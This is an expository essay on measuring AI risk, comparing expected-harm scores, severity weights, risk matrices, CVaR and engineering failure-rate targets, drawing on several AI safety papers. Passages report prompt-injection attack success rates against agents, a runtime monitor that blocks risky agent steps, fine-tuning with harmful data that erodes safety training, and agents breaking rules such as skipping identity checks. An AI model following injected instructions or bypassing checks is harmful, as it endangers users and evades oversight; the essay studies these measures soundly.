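Engineers often define risk as probability times damage. If the probability is per year and the damage is in euros, as in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, the result is an expected loss in euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, call this definition misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a common nuisance whenever probability times damage is the same for both, as it is for models A and B.

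Kaplan and Garrick define risk as a list of triplets, each containing a scenario, its probability and its damage. From the list, an analyst can draw a curve showing the probability of damage at least as bad as any given amount. For model A, that probability is 1 in 100 at a severity of 1 and zero at anything higher. For model B, it is 1 in 100,000 at every severity up to 1,000. The curves cross, so neither model is safer at every level of damage. Kaplan and Garrick accept that an analyst can reduce a curve to one number by deciding how much each amount of damage matters, but they warn of "a great loss of information".

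They also suggest a separate axis for each type of damage, such as deaths and lost property. To use a single severity scale for AI, evaluators have to rank a lie, a leaked password and a deleted file against one another before they attach weights.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, but the definition doesn't specify how to combine them. A draft of the Act on the website Digital Policy Alert also defined "significant risk", which depended on severity, intensity, probability, duration and who could be affected.

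### A safety score for agents

Rabanser and colleagues do multiply. They credit Kaplan and Garrick with the formula, although it is the product that Kaplan and Garrick rejected. Their safety score has two components:

compliance = share of tasks without a violation

harm score = 1 − average severity of the tasks with a violation

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

The last line equals 1 − P(violation) × E(severity, given a violation). A high harm score is good because it means violations were mild.

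An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, reads the record of each task, checks the agent's conduct against rules such as verifying a customer's identity, and grades errors from 0 to 10. The researchers then convert the grades into weights: 0.25 for grades from 1.5 to 5.5, 0.5 for those up to 8, and 1 for anything higher. If a task contains several errors, only the worst counts, so several minor errors in one task can't outweigh a severe error in another.

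The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks, leaving out 24 that contained mistakes. The newest leading models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones, and each company's most capable models had the best compliance scores. Most violations were of low or moderate severity. On τ-bench, the most common fault was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

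High-severity violations were rare on τ-bench, but the test was small. It ran each of 26 tasks five times, for 130 runs in total, and a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs would have only a 12% chance of appearing.

The score can also give very different agents the same grade. For example, agent G, which breaks a rule in 20% of tasks, always at low severity, can get the same grade as agent H, which breaks it in 5% of tasks, always at high severity.

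| | Agent G | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a violation | 20% | 5% |
| Weight of each violation | 0.25 | 1 |
| Compliance | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Harm score | 0.75 | 0 |
| Safety | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Agent G might misfile documents in one task out of five, while agent H permanently deletes them in one out of twenty. Rabanser and colleagues report both component scores, which show the difference between the two agents.

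However, the harm score can be misleading on its own. Suppose an agent commits 20 low-severity violations and one high-severity violation in 100 tasks, which gives it a harm score of 0.71. If its developer eliminates the 20 minor violations, the harm score falls to 0 because only the severe violation is left, even though the agent has improved. Its safety score correctly rises from 0.94 to 0.99.

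An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks and otherwise behaves well would have a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of consistency, predictability and robustness, adding safety as a fourth component would raise its overall reliability score from 0.80 to about 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because of cases like this.

Keeping safety separate prevents this, but the safety score is itself an average. A buyer who set a minimum safety score would still accept the catastrophic agent at any threshold up to 0.99.

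### Treating labels as quantities

In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell distinguishes qualitative assessments, which generally end in adjectives such as "small", from quantitative ones, which can describe the probability of each outcome. A severity score of the kind above falls between the two, because it assigns numbers to adjectives.

The levels "low", "medium" and "high" rank violations by severity but don't specify how much worse one level is than another. Any weights that increase with severity fit that order, but the choice of weights can change which of two systems appears more harmful. The table shows the total harm from 1,000 tasks, in which G commits 200 low-severity violations and H commits 50 high-severity ones.

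| Weights for low, medium and high | Agent G | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 200 | 150 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 200 | 5,000 |

The agents tie on the first scale, G is worse on the second, and H is 25 times as bad on the third.

A single severity level can also cover a huge range of harm. GPT-4o's instructions reserve the top grades for cases such as data loss and destructive operations, which could mean losing one document or a company's entire database. If two agents have "high" failures equally often, they get the same score, even if one agent's failures cost $1,000 each and the other's cost $1 million. Measures that average over the worst cases, such as conditional value at risk, can't recover that difference from the labels either.

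The boundaries between levels also create problems. On Rabanser and colleagues' scale, raising an error's grade from 5.5 to 5.6 doubles its weight, but raising it from 1.5 to 5.5 leaves the weight unchanged. GPT-4o's instructions describe grades from 6 to 8 as "high" and use them for exposed personal data and security problems. But the conversion gives these grades the medium weight, so a leak of personal data counts only twice as much as a wrong answer.

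### The dispute over risk matrices

Safety managers have long argued about similar problems. Many use a *risk matrix*, a table that turns a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed these tables mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

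Suppose a company calls a chatbot fault "common" if it occurs at least 50 times in 1,000 conversations and "serious" if it costs at least $50 each time. The company uses a matrix to rate a fault as high if it is both, medium if it is only one, and low if it is neither.

| Fault | Times per 1,000 conversations | Cost each time | Rating | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours | 60 | $15 | Medium | $900 |
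| Wrong delivery date | 40 | $35 | Low | $1,400 |
| Wrong refund | 15 | $60 | Medium | $900 |

The fault that does the most total harm gets the lowest rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this kind of reversal *risk inversion* and illustrates it with Cox's example of two fuel-leak hazards rated under a US military standard.

Cox warns that risk matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random, when more severe hazards tend to be rarer. AI misbehavior often follows that pattern, as Astra's did in OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks.

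Defenders of risk matrices reply that critics study the table in isolation from the way people use it. In a workshop, a matrix helps people stay on topic and discuss which hazards matter, and that discussion can be worth more than the rating. Participants can also overrule an absurd result. This defense is fair for meetings, but it doesn't apply to a score that software computes from thousands of labels without any discussion. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgments built into them, rather than abolishing them.

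eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post on Cox and the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard, makes a similar complaint about weighted scores, since the people who assign the scores and weights can be highly subjective. Money avoids part of the problem because a company can check an estimate of $60 per wrong refund against its accounts. It has no way to check a weight of 0.25.

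### Graders who disagree, and harm that didn't happen

Cox also points out that nobody can grade severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that two people can give the same risks opposite ratings. Using a single model instead of people makes the grades uniform but doesn't make them correct. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a model as judge raises its own reliability concerns, and they want to validate future safety measures against human judgment.

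Grading errors distort the average more on a steep severity scale. Suppose an agent commits only minor violations, and the grader mistakes 1% of them for grave ones. If a grave violation counts four times as much as a minor one, the average severity rises by 3%. If it counts 1,000 times as much, the average becomes about 11 times as high. A flatter scale reduces this distortion but understates grave harm. If few enough violations are flagged as grave, a developer can have people check each one before using a steep scale.

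Graders also need to know whether to grade what happened or what could have happened. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips an identity check because the caller volunteered a booking number. The caller is the real customer, so no harm results, but an impostor who guessed a booking number could have got through the same way. A compliance measure counts the skipped check as a violation regardless of the outcome.

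Suppose that 1 caller in 1,000 is an impostor who would steal $5,000 if the AI skipped the identity check. The expected harm of each skipped check is then $5. Grading by the worst possible outcome gives $5,000, which is a thousand times too high, while grading by the actual outcome gives zero in 999 cases out of 1,000. Estimating the expected harm requires the share of callers who are impostors, which isn't in the transcript.

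The instructions for GPT-4o's compliance check mix possible and actual harm in one scale. They define "high" severity as significant potential for harm and "critical" as immediate harm. In τ-bench, the customers are simulated and nobody loses money, so every severity grade there is a judgment about what would have happened with real customers.

The AI Act's definition of risk includes harm that may never occur, but the European Commission's text counts an event as a "serious incident" only if it directly or indirectly leads to a listed result, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The skipped identity check wouldn't qualify unless it led to one of those results. A count of serious incidents can therefore stay at zero even if an agent repeatedly takes the same dangerous shortcut.

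### Choosing the weights

For two models that each have one kind of failure, there is no need to agree on exact weights. Their expected harms are equal when

severity of B's failure / severity of A's failure = A's failure rate / B's failure rate.

For models A and B, the right-hand side is (1/100) / (1/100,000), or 1,000. B therefore does more expected harm than A if the severity ratio is above 1,000, and less if it is below.

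A manager may not know whether to give a lost archive a weight of 3,000 or 30,000, but can probably say whether losing it is worse than 1,000 customers arriving at a closed shop. If each wasted trip costs a customer $20, the models tie when losing an archive costs $20,000. A shop with good backups might estimate a smaller loss than that, and a hospital would estimate a far larger one.

On Rabanser and colleagues' scale, one failure can be at most four times as severe as another, so A would get the worse safety score no matter how much anyone valued the archive.

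The developer is the obvious candidate to set the weights, since it has the most data about how its models fail. But it has a reason to prefer weights that make its latest model look good. Publishing the weights before testing would reduce that temptation. Customers know better than the developer how much a failure would harm them, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that different uses may call for different weightings in their overall reliability score. But a customer may ignore harm to other people, such as a stranger whose data an agent leaks. That is the main argument for giving regulators or the public a say, though common weights would fit some uses badly.

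Pan and colleagues call for standard lists of AI failures with severity classes, because the field has no agreed definition of a failure. A shop and a hospital could still weight the same classes differently, and so reach different verdicts from the same number of failures in each class.

### Harms that good conduct can't offset

Under any finite set of weights, preventing enough minor failures can offset a severe one. If a wiped archive counts 1,000 times as much as a wrong opening time, a developer could offset one more wiped archive by preventing 1,000 wrong opening times. Some people would reject that trade at any ratio, particularly if the harm is irreversible or falls on someone who gets none of the benefit.

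Kaplan and Garrick argue the opposite: no risk is acceptable in isolation, and a much larger risk can be acceptable if it brings enough benefit. Turning down a risky option doesn't remove risk, because whatever replaces it has risks too. A hospital that rejects model B will still need people to handle its records, and people sometimes delete them.

The AI Act uses both approaches. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes its four tiers, which range from prohibited uses to largely unregulated ones. Smuha explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* that the Act bans some practices as unacceptably risky, including certain uses of AI to manipulate people. For other systems, the requirements get stricter as the risk rises.

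A company can obey a ban on a practice by not engaging in it, but it can't guarantee that a model will never wipe an archive by accident. As Kaplan and Garrick note, safeguards can shrink a risk but never bring it to zero. Giving the accident an infinite weight doesn't help, because any probability above zero would then make the expected harm infinite. A model that wipes an archive once in 100 conversations would rank no worse than one that does so once in 100 billion.

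A workable limit on accidents has to be a maximum probability. A hospital could first reject any model that wipes archives in more than 1 in a million conversations, then choose the remaining model with the lowest expected harm. It would reject Model B, which wipes archives in 1 in 100,000, no matter how well B did otherwise. If B's engineers cut the rate to 1 in a billion, B would pass, and its expected harm would be 0.000001, far below A's 0.01.

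Even at this limit of 1 in a million, a billion conversations would produce about 1,000 wiped archives. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify that many would have to limit the total instead, so the permitted rate would fall as more people used the model.

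## Measures that look at the worst cases

A hospital can set a maximum probability that a model will wipe its archives, but that limit covers only one kind of failure. To judge all of a model's failures together while focusing on the worst, researchers have borrowed measures that banks and investors use to describe large losses.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Let X be the severity of the harm in one conversation, with X = 0 if nothing goes wrong. *Value at risk* (VaR) at a level α, such as 99%, is

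VaR(α) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α.

At most 1% of conversations do more harm than the 99% VaR, but VaR doesn't show how much more. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) does, because it is the average severity within the worst 1 − α of conversations:

CVaR(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1.

The table gives both measures for models A and B from the opening example. A does harm of severity 1 in one of every 100 conversations, and B does harm of severity 1,000 in one of every 100,000.

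| Level | A, VaR | A, CVaR | B, VaR | B, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 99.999% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 99.9999% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At the 99.9% level, the worst 0.1% of A's conversations are all failures of severity 1, so their average is 1. Only 1 in 100 of B's worst 0.1% is a failure, so the average is 1,000/100 = 10.

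Up to the 99% level, the tail includes every failure of both models, so their CVaR is equal because their expected harm is equal. B's CVaR is ten times A's at the 99.9% level and a thousand times A's at 99.999%. By VaR, A is worse at both of those levels, because B's failures are too rare to cross the cutoff.

Changing the level can also change whether A or B has the worse CVaR. If a wiped archive counts as 200 instead of 1,000, B's CVaR is 0.2 at the 99% level and 2 at the 99.9% level. A's CVaR is 1 at both levels, so A is worse at 99% and B is worse at 99.9%. A company therefore has to choose the level as carefully as it chooses severity weights.

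*Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) describes CVaR in general as a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it. For B at 99.9%, VaR is 0, so CVaR is 99% × 0 + 1% × 1,000 = 10. A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average of all cases at or above VaR. Because every conversation in B is at or above 0, the shortcut averages all of them and wrongly gives 0.01. This matters for AI because most conversations do no harm, so VaR is often exactly zero.

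### Four conditions for a measure of risk

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four conditions that a measure of investment risk should meet, and called a measure *coherent* if it meets all four. The version below adapts the conditions to harm, with ρ(X) as the risk of X.

| Condition | In symbols | For model behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y in every case, ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | A model that never does more harm than another in the same situation can't get a worse rating. |
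| Translation invariance | ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c | If every conversation costs users an extra $1, the risk rises by $1. |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for λ ≥ 0 | If every failure becomes twice as severe, the risk doubles. |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | Two agents together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks. |

Positive homogeneity is the easiest to dispute. A company that can absorb a loss of $1 million may go bankrupt from a loss of $10 million, so it could reasonably treat the larger loss as more than ten times as bad.

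VaR fails the condition of subadditivity. Suppose two agents each lose $100 with probability 4%, independently of each other. Each has a 95% VaR of 0, because it loses nothing 96% of the time. The chance that neither loses anything is only 0.96² = 92.16%, so their joint VaR is $100. CVaR behaves better. For one agent it is (0.04 × 100)/0.05 = $80. For the pair, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 0.16% in which both lose and 4.84% in which one does, so the joint CVaR is

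(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 = $103.20,

which is less than 80 + 80.

A company that approved agents one at a time, requiring each to have a 95% VaR of 0, could therefore take on a lot of risk without breaking its rule. With 17 of these agents, there is about a 50% chance that at least one loses $100.

VaR also mishandles failures with a shared cause. If the two agents always fail together, they lose $200 with probability 4%, and their joint VaR falls back to $0. By VaR, the pair that fails together is therefore safer than the independent pair, although its CVaR is higher ($160 instead of $103.20).

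Expected harm, CVaR at any level and the maximum are all coherent. A misbehavior rate is not coherent, because it stays the same when every failure doubles in severity. The coherence conditions are therefore a reason to reject VaR and misbehavior rates, but they don't determine whether to judge a model by its average or worst outcome.

Artzner and colleagues also showed that scenario-based methods can produce any coherent measure. The evaluator assigns probabilities to the possible cases in several ways, calculates the expected harm under each assignment, and takes the highest result. CVaR at 99.9% allows every assignment that makes no case more than 1,000 times as likely as it originally was. The probability of B's failures can then rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, which gives an expected harm of 10. CVaR can therefore also be read as the expected harm if the mix of conversations changed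 in the worst way this limit allows, an interpretation that suits AI models well.

### From the average to the maximum

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), made CVaR practical to reduce by calculating VaR at the same time. Their formula is

CVaR(α) = the minimum over c of c + E[max(X − c, 0)]/(1 − α).

The number c is a trial threshold, and the second term is the average harm beyond it, scaled up. For A at the 99.9% level, with c between 0 and 1, the expression is c + 1,000 × 0.01 × (1 − c) = 10 − 9c, which is lowest at c = 1, where it equals 1. For B, it is c + 1,000 × 0.00001 × (1,000 − c) = 10 + 0.99c, which is lowest at c = 0, where it equals 10. In both cases, the c that gives the lowest value is the VaR. A developer who wants to reduce a model's CVaR can adjust the model and c together, without finding the VaR first.

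CVaR gives no weight to anything outside the tail and equal weight to everything in it. A *spectral* measure allows other patterns:

M = ∫ σ(u) × VaR(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The weights σ(u) must add up to 1 and can't fall as the cases get worse. Equal weights give the average. An evaluator who cares about both ordinary and extreme harm could take half the average plus half the CVaR.

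An *entropic* measure weights severity exponentially:

ρ = (1/β) × log E[exp(βX)].

It approaches the average when β is close to zero and the maximum when β is large.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Half average, half CVaR at 99.9% | 0.505 | 5.005 |
| Entropic, β = 0.001 | 0.0100 | 0.0172 |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 | 0.0100 | 19.9 |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 0.0105 | 885 |
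| Maximum | 1 | 1,000 |

B's score rises more than a thousandfold as β goes from 0.001 to 0.01, while A's hardly changes. Few people could say which value of β matches their attitude to a wiped archive. The entropic measure also lacks positive homogeneity, so converting the losses from dollars to cents changes the comparison unless β is rescaled to match.

### Tail scores for eleven models

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, applied CVaR to language models. They gave 11 models, including Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama versions from 2024 and 2025, the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each graded every response without knowing which model wrote it. They gave each response a separate score from 0 to 1 for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (roughly, whether the response is factually sound).

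The four grades h combine into one score for the response,

L = −log(1 − h₁) − log(1 − h₂) − log(1 − h₃) − log(1 − h₄),

which grows steeply as any grade approaches 1. A single grade of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a grade of 0.99 adds 4.6. The main result for each model is the CVaR of L at 95%, the average over its worst 45 or so responses.

| Model | Average L | CVaR at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 |
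| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.209 | 5.29 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 |

Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages hide large differences in the tail, but their results support this only weakly. Ranking all 11 models by average L instead of CVaR changes the order of only one pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ranking them by a simpler average, the mean estimated probability of any harm, also gives nearly the same order as CVaR (rank correlation 0.98). The abstract mentions models with similar average risk whose tails differ more than twofold, but in the published results, any two models whose CVaR differs that much also have averages that differ by a factor of at least 2.8.

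The paper's example of a "decision flip" is GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek Chat, whose averages are close but whose CVaR differs by about 0.45. But they rank seventh and eighth on both measures, so their order doesn't change. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in CVaR runs from −0.23 to 1.25, so chance could explain it.

The tail scores are more useful for identifying what goes wrong in the worst responses. Bias accounts for 44% of Llama 3.3 70B's tail score, while epistemic problems are the largest part of GPT-4o's, at 32%, so the developers of the two models would start with different fixes. A low score is harder to interpret, because a model can get one by refusing to answer. Two of the judges were also models being tested, but leaving out any one judge changed the ranking only slightly.

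### Fine-tuning with a limit on bad cases

Developers can also use tail measures to change a model. Fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) can weaken a model's earlier safety training. The usual remedy limits the average loss of safety. With a limit of 0.1, a model can still lose 2 on 5% of the safety examples if it loses nothing on the rest.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of bad cases instead. For each safety example, Δ measures how much less likely the model has become to write the safe answer. They require

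P(Δ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − α,

which is the same as requiring the VaR of Δ to be no higher than τ. A count of violations gives training nothing to work with, since a tiny change in the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace it with a stricter condition that changes smoothly enough for training:

average of max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0) ≤ α.

Their main experiments use τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05. With those numbers, the condition simplifies to

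average of max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.005.

So in practice they limit an average, though one in which gains on some examples can't cancel losses on others. The limit is tight enough to control the tail as well. Putting c = 0 into Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula shows that the 95% CVaR of Δ can't exceed 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. The experiments therefore can't show whether giving the tail extra weight helps, because the limit penalizes all losses at the same rate.

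In the main test, half of the fine-tuning data was harmful requests with harmful answers. The table shows the results for Qwen 3.5 4B, a small open model, on judging the sentiment of sentences and on school mathematics. A classifier checked the model's answers to 700 other harmful prompts, and "Flagged" is the share of answers it marked as harmful.

| | Sentiment: flagged | Sentiment: accuracy | Math: flagged | Math: accuracy |
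|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| With the safety limit | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The method lowers accuracy by less than two points on the sentiment task, but in mathematics it prevents most of the learning that would otherwise have taken place. It also roughly doubles the time each training step takes, and it can only preserve the safety a model already had. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave flagged answers to 79% of the harmful prompts before this fine-tuning and to about as many afterwards.

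Entesari and Fazlyab also report the harm level that 90% of the Qwen answers fall below, which measures the tail directly. For the larger Qwen 3.5 9B, SafeLoRA, an older method that corrects the model after fine-tuning, did better on this measure in all three tasks. The model learned less mathematics with SafeLoRA, but it was also slightly more accurate on the sentiment task.

### A risk budget for agents

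*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes TAS, a system that checks an agent's steps as it works, without changing the model. TAS gives each task a risk budget of 20, and each completed step uses up some of it. Before a step, TAS generates 200 possible outcomes, scores the risk of each, and calculates a spectral measure of roughly the worst 5%. If the result exceeds the remaining budget, TAS blocks the step and the agent tries another. If several attempts fail, the task ends with a safe standard reply.

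Suppose an agent has 6 left in its risk budget. Of the 200 outcomes for its next step, 189 have a risk of 1 and 11 have a risk of 9. The average risk is 1.44, well within the budget, but the tail score is 9, so TAS blocks the step. The spectral weights rise by only about 5% within the tail, so the measure is almost the same as CVaR.

The researchers tested TAS with four main models against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent to follow. The figures are averages across the four models.

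| | No defense | TAS | TAS with an average instead of the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the user's prompt that succeed | 76.9% | 45.2% | 78.9% |
| Attacks in tool results that succeed | 48.6% | 29.7% | 46.8% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 61.8% | 63.6% | 58.9% |

The average-based version barely helps. This may be partly because an average is never higher than the corresponding tail score, so the same budget of 20 would be a looser limit. A fairer comparison would lower the budget for the average until both versions blocked the same number of harmless steps. But the average-based version also completed fewer ordinary tasks, which a looser limit wouldn't explain.

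TAS needs 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended agent, mostly to generate the possible outcomes. Its effect on usefulness is harder to determine, because the paper's rates of wrongly flagged harmless cases appear to count tasks that failed for any reason. For GPT-4o on a benchmark called AgentDojo, the paper reports a rate of 36.68% with TAS and 43.26% with no defense, even though an agent with no defense can't flag anything. Both numbers equal 100% minus the share of tasks completed.

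A shared budget could also penalize long tasks. Under the rule-based part of the scoring, a low-risk step that only reads data scores 0.4, so 50 such steps would exhaust the budget even though none of them is dangerous.

### Few cases, uncertain scales and selected prompts

A tail measure uses only a small part of the data. Eshra and colleagues note that the expected number of observations beyond a severity threshold shrinks in proportion to the probability of crossing it. In a test of 10,000 conversations, the worst 0.1% is ten conversations. B's true CVaR is 10, but this test can never produce that estimate. There is a 90% chance that B doesn't fail in any of the 10,000 conversations, which makes its estimated CVaR 0 and makes it look safer than A. If B fails once, the estimate is 1,000/10 = 100.

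Switching to the average doesn't solve the problem for B, since the same test would put its expected harm at either 0 or at least 0.1, although the true value is 0.01. The average helps more when harm is spread over many responses. For Llama 3.1 405B in SHARP, the confidence interval is about 7% either way for the average and about 20% for CVaR.

CVaR also depends heavily on the severity scale. On Rabanser and colleagues' scale, where A's failures would count 0.25 and B's 1, the CVaR at 99.9% is 0.25 for A and 0.01 for B. The scale is so flat that A scores worse than B even on a measure of the tail. VaR has an advantage here because it picks out one case by rank, and that case is the same on any scale that keeps failures in the same order.

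SHARP shows how much the scale matters with real responses. Its combined harm scores run from 0 to 1, and on that scale the CVaR at 95% is 0.962 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.998 for Llama 3.1 405B. On a logarithmic scale, the values are 3.50 and 8.40. The responses and grades are the same, but the gap looks trivial on the first scale and large on the second. Abhishek and colleagues describe both scores as meaningful only for ordering responses, but any average of them, including CVaR, depends on the distances between scores.

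Extreme scores can also depend on the small constant added before taking the logarithm. The researchers add one millionth because the logarithm of zero is infinite. A grade of exactly 1 then adds 13.8 to a response's score, whereas it would add 6.9 if they had used one thousandth.

The worst 5% of selected prompts can correspond to a much smaller share of ordinary use. If 1 in 1,000 ordinary messages resembled SHARP's prompts and the rest were harmless, SHARP's worst 5% would correspond to the worst 1 in 20,000 messages, a level of 99.995%. Differences between prompts explain 26% of the variation in SHARP's scores and differences between models explain 14%, so another set of prompts could change the results considerably.

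### When the plain average is enough

If model A's developer halves its failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, 5,000 fewer customers get the wrong opening hours in a million conversations. But A's CVaR at 99.9% stays at 1, because failures still fill the worst 0.1% of conversations. A developer who tried to improve only that measure would have no reason to make this change.

The average is the better guide for small harms that add up, and it becomes a better guide to the total as the number of conversations grows. The table applies CVaR at the 99% level to the total harm from many conversations, assuming that failures are independent.

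| Conversations | Average total harm, A and B | Worst 1% of totals, A | Worst 1% of totals, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10,300 | 19,300 |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 10.0 million | 10.3 million |

Over a billion conversations, bad luck adds only about 3% even to B's total harm, so an insurer covering all of B's users could set its prices mainly by expected harm.

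That wouldn't work if a single trigger could wipe thousands of archives on the same day, because the total would then vary much more.

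## Failure-rate targets from safety engineering

Engineers who design aircraft and chemical plants also have to weigh frequent small failures against rare disasters. Instead of using a single score, they usually sort failures by severity and set a *failure-rate target* for each class, the maximum tolerated probability of failure per hour, use or interaction. Classes with worse outcomes have lower targets. Good results in one class can't make up for missing the target in another.

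### Aviation's one in a billion

The best-known targets are in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice to makers of large aircraft on how to show that their systems are safe.

| Class | Typical effect | Tolerated probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
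| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity from "minor" makes the limit 100 times stricter, so the FAA tolerates a minor failure a million times as often as a catastrophic one. If the tolerated expected harm were the same in every class, a catastrophe would count as a million times as bad as a minor failure. On Rabanser and colleagues' scale, the ratio of the two harms is four.

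The limits apply to each *failure condition*, such as losing all control of the rudder, and not to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if the goal is less than one accident per 10 million hours and a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause one, each condition gets a hundredth of the total, or one per billion hours. Rabanser and colleagues describe the FAA's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That figure is about 100 times too strict if read as a limit for the whole aircraft.

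The FAA requires catastrophes to be sufficiently improbable, and a calculation alone is generally not enough to show this. With narrow exceptions, it also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

Some regulators set two limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must show that it has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

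### The levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that keep machinery safe, such as an automatic shutdown for a chemical reactor. It defines four *safety integrity levels*. The table gives the band for each level from a draft of the standard (IEC, 1997).

| Level | Failure when needed (occasional use) | Dangerous failure per hour (constant use) |
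|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Suppose a reactor overheats once in 10 years and explodes unless the shutdown system works, and the owner tolerates one explosion in 50,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail in at most 10/50,000, or 1 in 5,000, of the cases where the plant needs it, which puts it in level 3.

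Rabanser and colleagues give the requirement for level 4 as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000, which doesn't match either column. For occasional use, 1 in 100,000 is the bottom of the level 4 band, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the second edition of the standard, sets it as the lowest figure anyone may claim for a single system. For constant use, a rate just below 1 in 100,000 per hour meets only level 1.

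These numbers also mean less for software than for hardware. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, but software fails because of mistakes in its design. The IEC accepts that the probability of such systematic failures generally can't be quantified, but it lets a developer claim to have met the target after meeting all the standard's requirements. A level 4 rating for software is therefore evidence more of a careful process than of a measured failure rate.

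### Large accidents and small outages

A limit per hour or per use doesn't distinguish 100 accidents that each kill one person from one accident that kills 100. For accidents with many victims, engineers draw a *frequency-number (F-N) curve*. For each number of deaths N, it shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. The curve has to stay below a limit line.

Suppose an imaginary plant has an accident that kills 5 people once in 1,000 years, one that kills 50 once in 20,000 years, and one that kills 500 once in a million years. Accidents with at least 50 deaths then have a yearly frequency of

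1/20,000 + 1/1,000,000 = 0.000051.

If the limit is F = 0.01/N, the allowed frequency at 50 deaths is 0.01/50 = 0.0002, and the plant passes, as it does at 5 and 500 deaths. If the limit is F = 0.1/N², the allowed frequency at 50 deaths is 0.1/2,500 = 0.00004, and the plant fails. An accident ten times as large has to be ten times as rare under the first limit and a hundred times as rare under the second, so choosing between them means deciding how heavily to weight severity.

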